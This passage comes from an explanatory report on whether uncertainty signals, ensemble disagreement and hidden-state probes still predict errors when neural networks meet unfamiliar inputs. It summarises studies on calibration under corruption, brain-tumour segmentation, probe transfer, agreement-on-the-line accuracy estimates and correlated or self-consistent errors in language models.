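Gorbett and Jana's method avoids training a second model by using an existing one, which scores the first model's answer in one additional pass. Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement between models was most informative when a model's own answers varied least. Consulting the second model only when the first is unsure would therefore save computation, but it would skip the answers where the second model helps most.

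## Do the signals still track loss on unfamiliar inputs?

Engineers set thresholds, temperatures and probe weights using inputs with known answers. Once in use, the network receives other kinds of input, and a signal can fail in three ways. Its scale can shift, so that a fixed threshold flags too many answers or too few. It can stop ranking errors above correct answers. It can also respond to unfamiliar features that cause no errors.

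The table illustrates the first two failures with an uncertainty score and a threshold of 0.5.

| Inputs | Scores of right answers | Scores of wrong answers | AUROC | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.8 | 1 | Both errors |
| Unfamiliar, scale drifts | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 | 0.3, 0.4 | 1 | Nothing |
| Unfamiliar, ranking breaks | 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.33 | Two right answers |

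Suppose the scale of a signal drifts on unfamiliar inputs, so that every score halves. The two errors still have the highest scores, but both now fall below the threshold. A few labelled examples of the new kind would be enough to reset the threshold. If the ranking changes instead, so that some correct predictions score higher than errors, no threshold can fully separate the two.

Unfamiliar inputs don't always cause more errors. Suppose a network makes 10 errors on 100 daylight photographs and 10 on 100 photographs taken at dusk, which are new to it. A signal that has one value for every daylight photograph and a higher value for every dusk photograph has an AUROC of 1 for detecting novelty but 0.5 for detecting errors. Activation norms are usually tested on whether they separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones, and a good result on that test doesn't show that they predict errors.

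### Calibration under growing corruption

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the standard early test of calibration on changed inputs in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They distorted the test photographs of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. The correct labels stayed the same, so the researchers could still measure accuracy and calibration.

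Accuracy and calibration both worsened with every method as the images became more damaged. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly damaged images, but its calibration error rose sharply as the damage increased. A temperature fitted on clean images corrects only for the overconfidence found there, and heavy damage makes the network more overconfident.

Temperature scaling was still better than no correction on images, but worse on advertising data. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to predict clicks, then replaced a growing share of the category values in the test data with random ones. The network rescaled using familiar data had a higher, and therefore worse, Brier score than the original.

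Ensembles of ten networks had the highest accuracy on damaged images and the lowest calibration error when the damage was heavy. Ensembles of five gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones under medium or heavy damage, so extra capacity of that kind did not explain the ensembles' lead. Abe and colleagues' argument was about single networks large enough to match an ensemble's performance, so this result doesn't refute it.

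The ensembles did not lead in every test. On the advertising data, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensembles once more than 60% of the category values were random. When digit classifiers received images of letters from the Not-MNIST dataset, most methods made confident predictions, although no answer could be right.

### Altered brain scans

Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, ran a similar test on networks that outline brain tumours in MRI scans. They trained three networks of the same design from different random starts and tested them on unseen scans from 271 patients. They then altered the scans with noise, blur, uneven brightness or changed contrast, each at two or three settings, and ran the networks again.

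In and around the tumour, they compared a single network's uncertainty (one minus its output confidence) with disagreement (the variance of the three networks' probabilities at each point).

Blur and uneven brightness reduced performance the most. At the most uneven brightness, the single network's Dice score (its overlap with the correct outlines, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.900 to 0.882 and its calibration error rose about 25%, from 0.077 to 0.096, but its uncertainty rose only about 5%. Ensemble disagreement rose 23%, and it rose 31% under the heaviest blur.

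These percentages make disagreement look more sensitive than it is, because variance is a squared quantity. A 23% rise in variance means the typical distance between the networks' probabilities grew by about 11%. That is still twice the single network's response, but less than the 18% rise in the shortfall from perfect overlap, from 0.100 to 0.118.

The ranking of points within a scan hardly changed, with an AUROC for errors of about 0.86 instead of 0.87. The single network's uncertainty scores therefore still indicated fairly well where its errors were, but their overall scale did not reflect how many there were.

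The reported rises are averages over all the scans, so they don't show whether disagreement identifies the scans the network handled badly. Noise and contrast changes barely affected accuracy, so they would have been a good test of whether the signals also rise on unfamiliar inputs that the network still handles well, but Shet and colleagues plot the signals only for blur and uneven brightness. They also used one random version of each alteration and chose the maximum severity themselves.

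Real changes in the inputs can be harsher. On 450 scans from the organisers of a tumour-segmentation challenge, an ensemble of five networks had an overlap of 0.875 for the whole tumour, compared with 0.925 for single networks in the internal tests, though the two set-ups also differed in other ways. The typical failure was to miss small, separate tumours. We can't tell from the challenge results whether disagreement between the networks would have revealed these omissions.

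### Does a correctness direction transfer?

A trained readout has more to lose on unfamiliar inputs than a formula does, because its weights may depend on peculiarities of the training questions. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested this with a very simple probe. They recorded a language model's hidden vector $h$ at the last token of each question, before the model answered. They then took the average vector for questions that the model went on to answer correctly, $\mu_1$, and the average for those it got wrong, $\mu_0$. The score of a new question is its position along the line between them:

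$$s(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^\top(\mu_1-\mu_0)}{\|\mu_1-\mu_0\|}, \qquad \mu = \tfrac12(\mu_0+\mu_1)$$

They computed this direction from TriviaQA for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using separate questions to choose the layer, and applied it unchanged to five other datasets. For comparison, they trained a classifier on another company's model's embeddings of the question text, which contain no information about the model under test. The table shows the range of AUROC across the six models.

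| Questions | Correctness direction | Classifier on question text |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Winners of Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The text classifier was slightly better for most models on TriviaQA, but the direction usually transferred better to other factual questions. On GSM8K, whose problems take several steps, the direction was close to guessing. It worked on sums such as 5 plus 2, so the presence of numbers doesn't explain the failure. A direction computed from GSM8K did reasonably well on that dataset, so the hidden states contained relevant information, but along a different direction.

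The direction may transfer partly because it reflects how well the model knows the subject of the question. Among the people whose birth years Mistral 7B got right, Darwin and Einstein had some of the highest scores. A subject's fame would help predict correctness on questions about people, cities and trivia but not on a word problem about selling clips, and it wouldn't obviously explain why the direction also works on simple sums. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret the direction as a form of confidence, since questions that a model answered with "I don't know" lay at its low end.

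They did not compare the direction with output probabilities. The model's stated confidence was usually a weaker signal than the direction, but for Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic it had a higher AUROC (0.913 against 0.835). Because AUROC measures only ranking, these results don't show whether a threshold chosen on TriviaQA would work on the other datasets.

### Other tasks and longer answers

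In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) focus on the missing comparison with output probabilities. They trained more than 2,000 probes on question answering and summarisation, using 1,800 examples for each probe. The five training conditions ranged from using the test dataset's own questions to using a single dataset from another task. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio for Llama 3.1 8B, where 0 is no better than withholding answers at random. The hidden-state probe is a small neural network that reads a middle layer, averaged over the answer's tokens. The attention probe is a small transformer trained on attention features.

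| Training data | Hidden states, short answers | Attention, short answers | Hidden states, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Other datasets, both tasks | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, other task | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, other task | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The probability of the whole answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57 on short answers. Both probes scored higher than it on familiar data but lower on all other data. On long answers it was useless (-0.01), so none of these signals was a good option for unfamiliar long texts.

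The ranking no longer held, but linear probes fitted to each dataset separately still worked. The hidden states therefore still contained information about errors, but the relation between the two had changed.

Some probe designs that scored about the same on familiar data differed widely on unfamiliar data, so testing only on familiar data would give little reason to prefer the better ones. On familiar data, a probe on the last answer token scored 0.57 and one on the average over all answer tokens scored 0.58. When the training data came from the other task, they scored 0.09 and 0.25. Probes on final layers also transferred worse than probes on middle layers.

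The measure of correctness also affects the scores, especially for long answers. The scores in the table are based on AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency. When Stacey and colleagues used another language model's judgements instead, the same kind of probe, trained on other datasets, scored 0.14 on long answers rather than 0.03. That is still less than half its score on familiar data.

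One method uses novelty to decide which signal to trust. It measures how far an answer's hidden vector lies from the training examples, and shifts weight from the probe to the answer's probability as the distance grows. On short answers from Llama, it scored 0.66 on familiar data and never fell below 0.57. A novelty detector can therefore be useful even if it doesn't predict errors itself. The method can't help with long answers, because the probability it falls back on is uninformative for them.

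*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 sets of features on seven datasets. Raw hidden states and attention features did best on familiar data but lost much of their lead on other datasets. Compressed features, such as the largest output probabilities or measures of how much internal states vary, kept more of their performance. More flexible probes generally transferred worse than linear ones. However, Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes could be less robust than flexible ones, depending on the training method, so neither type is a safe default.

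Srey and colleagues then took probes trained only on short benchmark answers and applied them to individual claims in longer texts about people, books, films and other subjects. The best of these probes were competitive with methods that need no training, including some that sample five answers per question. But results varied with the model and the subject, and several combinations performed close to chance. Carmichael's Wikipedia-trained probes also gave uneven results on question answering. All of these studies used English text, so they don't show whether a probe trained in one language works in another.

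### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Researchers can also use disagreement between networks to estimate how much accuracy will fall on a new kind of input, without labels for it. Miller and colleagues found that, on many datasets, the accuracies of different networks on familiar and unfamiliar images lie along a straight line once each accuracy is converted to a probit (the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left). *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) built on this by showing that agreement between pairs of networks follows the same pattern, and that the two lines nearly coincide.

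Their discovery suggests a simple procedure:

1. Measure how often each pair of networks gives the same answer on familiar inputs, and how often on unfamiliar ones.
2. Convert these rates to probits and fit a line, with slope $a$ and intercept $b$.
3. If the points lie close to the line, use it to convert a network's familiar accuracy into an estimate of its unfamiliar accuracy:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{unfamiliar accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}) + b$$

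Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function. For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of -0.239. If a network has 90% accuracy on clean images, the probit of its accuracy is 1.28. The line converts this to 0.88, or 81% accuracy on the foggy images. The line fitted to the actual accuracies gives 80%.

| Unfamiliar images | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | $R^2$, accuracy | $R^2$, agreement |
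|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs (ImageNetV2) | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Cancer tissue | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 |

The relation did not hold for images of cancer tissue or images from wildlife cameras. Networks with similar accuracy on familiar images had very different accuracies on the new ones, and agreement no longer lay on a line either. Users can check agreement without labels, so the lack of a line gives them some warning that the estimate is unreliable. Where the relation held, the full method of Baek and colleagues had an average error of at most two percentage points.

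This relation requires less than Jiang and colleagues' result that disagreement equals error if the ensemble is calibrated. The networks can differ in design, and their agreement need not equal their accuracy. But the relation is an empirical regularity and isn't guaranteed to hold on a new dataset. The lines for agreement and accuracy had the same slope and intercept only for neural networks, not for random forests or other classifiers. Like the earlier result, the relation can't identify which answers are wrong, and it can miss errors that all the networks share.

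### Errors learned as facts

A language model can make confident errors on subjects it knows well. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". "Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together, and the same association gives the right answer about where he studied.

In one study, researchers had LLaMA-3 8B complete 12,293 factual statements and sorted its errors by cause. They blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they attributed the error to a learned association. There were 1,406 of these errors and 7,381 others.

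Existing detectors identified the other errors with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but errors from associations with only 0.48 to 0.69. Activation norms followed the same pattern: in the middle layers, the vectors at the subject's name were about 5% shorter for the other errors than for correct answers, but about the same length for errors from associations. The sorting explains some of this similarity, because it selects errors that depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. But changing the hidden states directly, instead of blocking attention, also affected these errors and correct answers similarly.

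Novelty detection doesn't help catch errors from associations, because they are more common for well-known subjects. They made up 1% of answers about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 14% of answers about those with the most. Training the model to refuse also worked less well on these errors. It learned to decline only 33% of the questions behind them, compared with 82% of the questions behind ordinary errors.

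*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) selected confident errors by repetition instead. It called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong answer. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but about as many self-consistent ones. The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of error from correct answers on TriviaQA.

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B, self-consistent | Llama 3.1 8B, other errors | Qwen2.5 7B, self-consistent | Qwen2.5 7B, other errors |
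|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on another dataset | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Same, with a second model's hidden states | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

As expected, semantic entropy fails on errors that the model repeats in every sample. Correct answers sometimes vary between samples, so they can have higher semantic entropy than these errors. Tan and colleagues' probes did much better than those in Carmichael's test on popular misconceptions, which were close to guessing. One likely reason is that Tan and colleagues trained theirs specifically on self-consistent errors. They did not test attention entropy.

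A second model's hidden states helped in every case in the table. For Qwen2.5 7B on science questions, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B's hidden states alone reached 0.874, and adding Qwen's raised this only to 0.879, so most of the improvement came from using a larger model. Llama 3.1 70B also consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent one.

Other comparisons found much more overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models often chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, and more accurate models made more similar errors. One pair with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

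*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If the errors were equally large, averaging three such forecasts would reduce the mean squared error by only 15%, compared with 67% if they were also independent. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If three forecasters all correctly give an event a 60% chance and it happens, each has an error of 0.4. The study contrasts its figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but took those from earlier work.

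*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote was wrong on 15.7% of the questions, but all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6%, so at least one model gave the correct answer in about nine in ten of the vote's errors. Whether that dissent is a useful warning depends on how often models also dissent when the majority is right.
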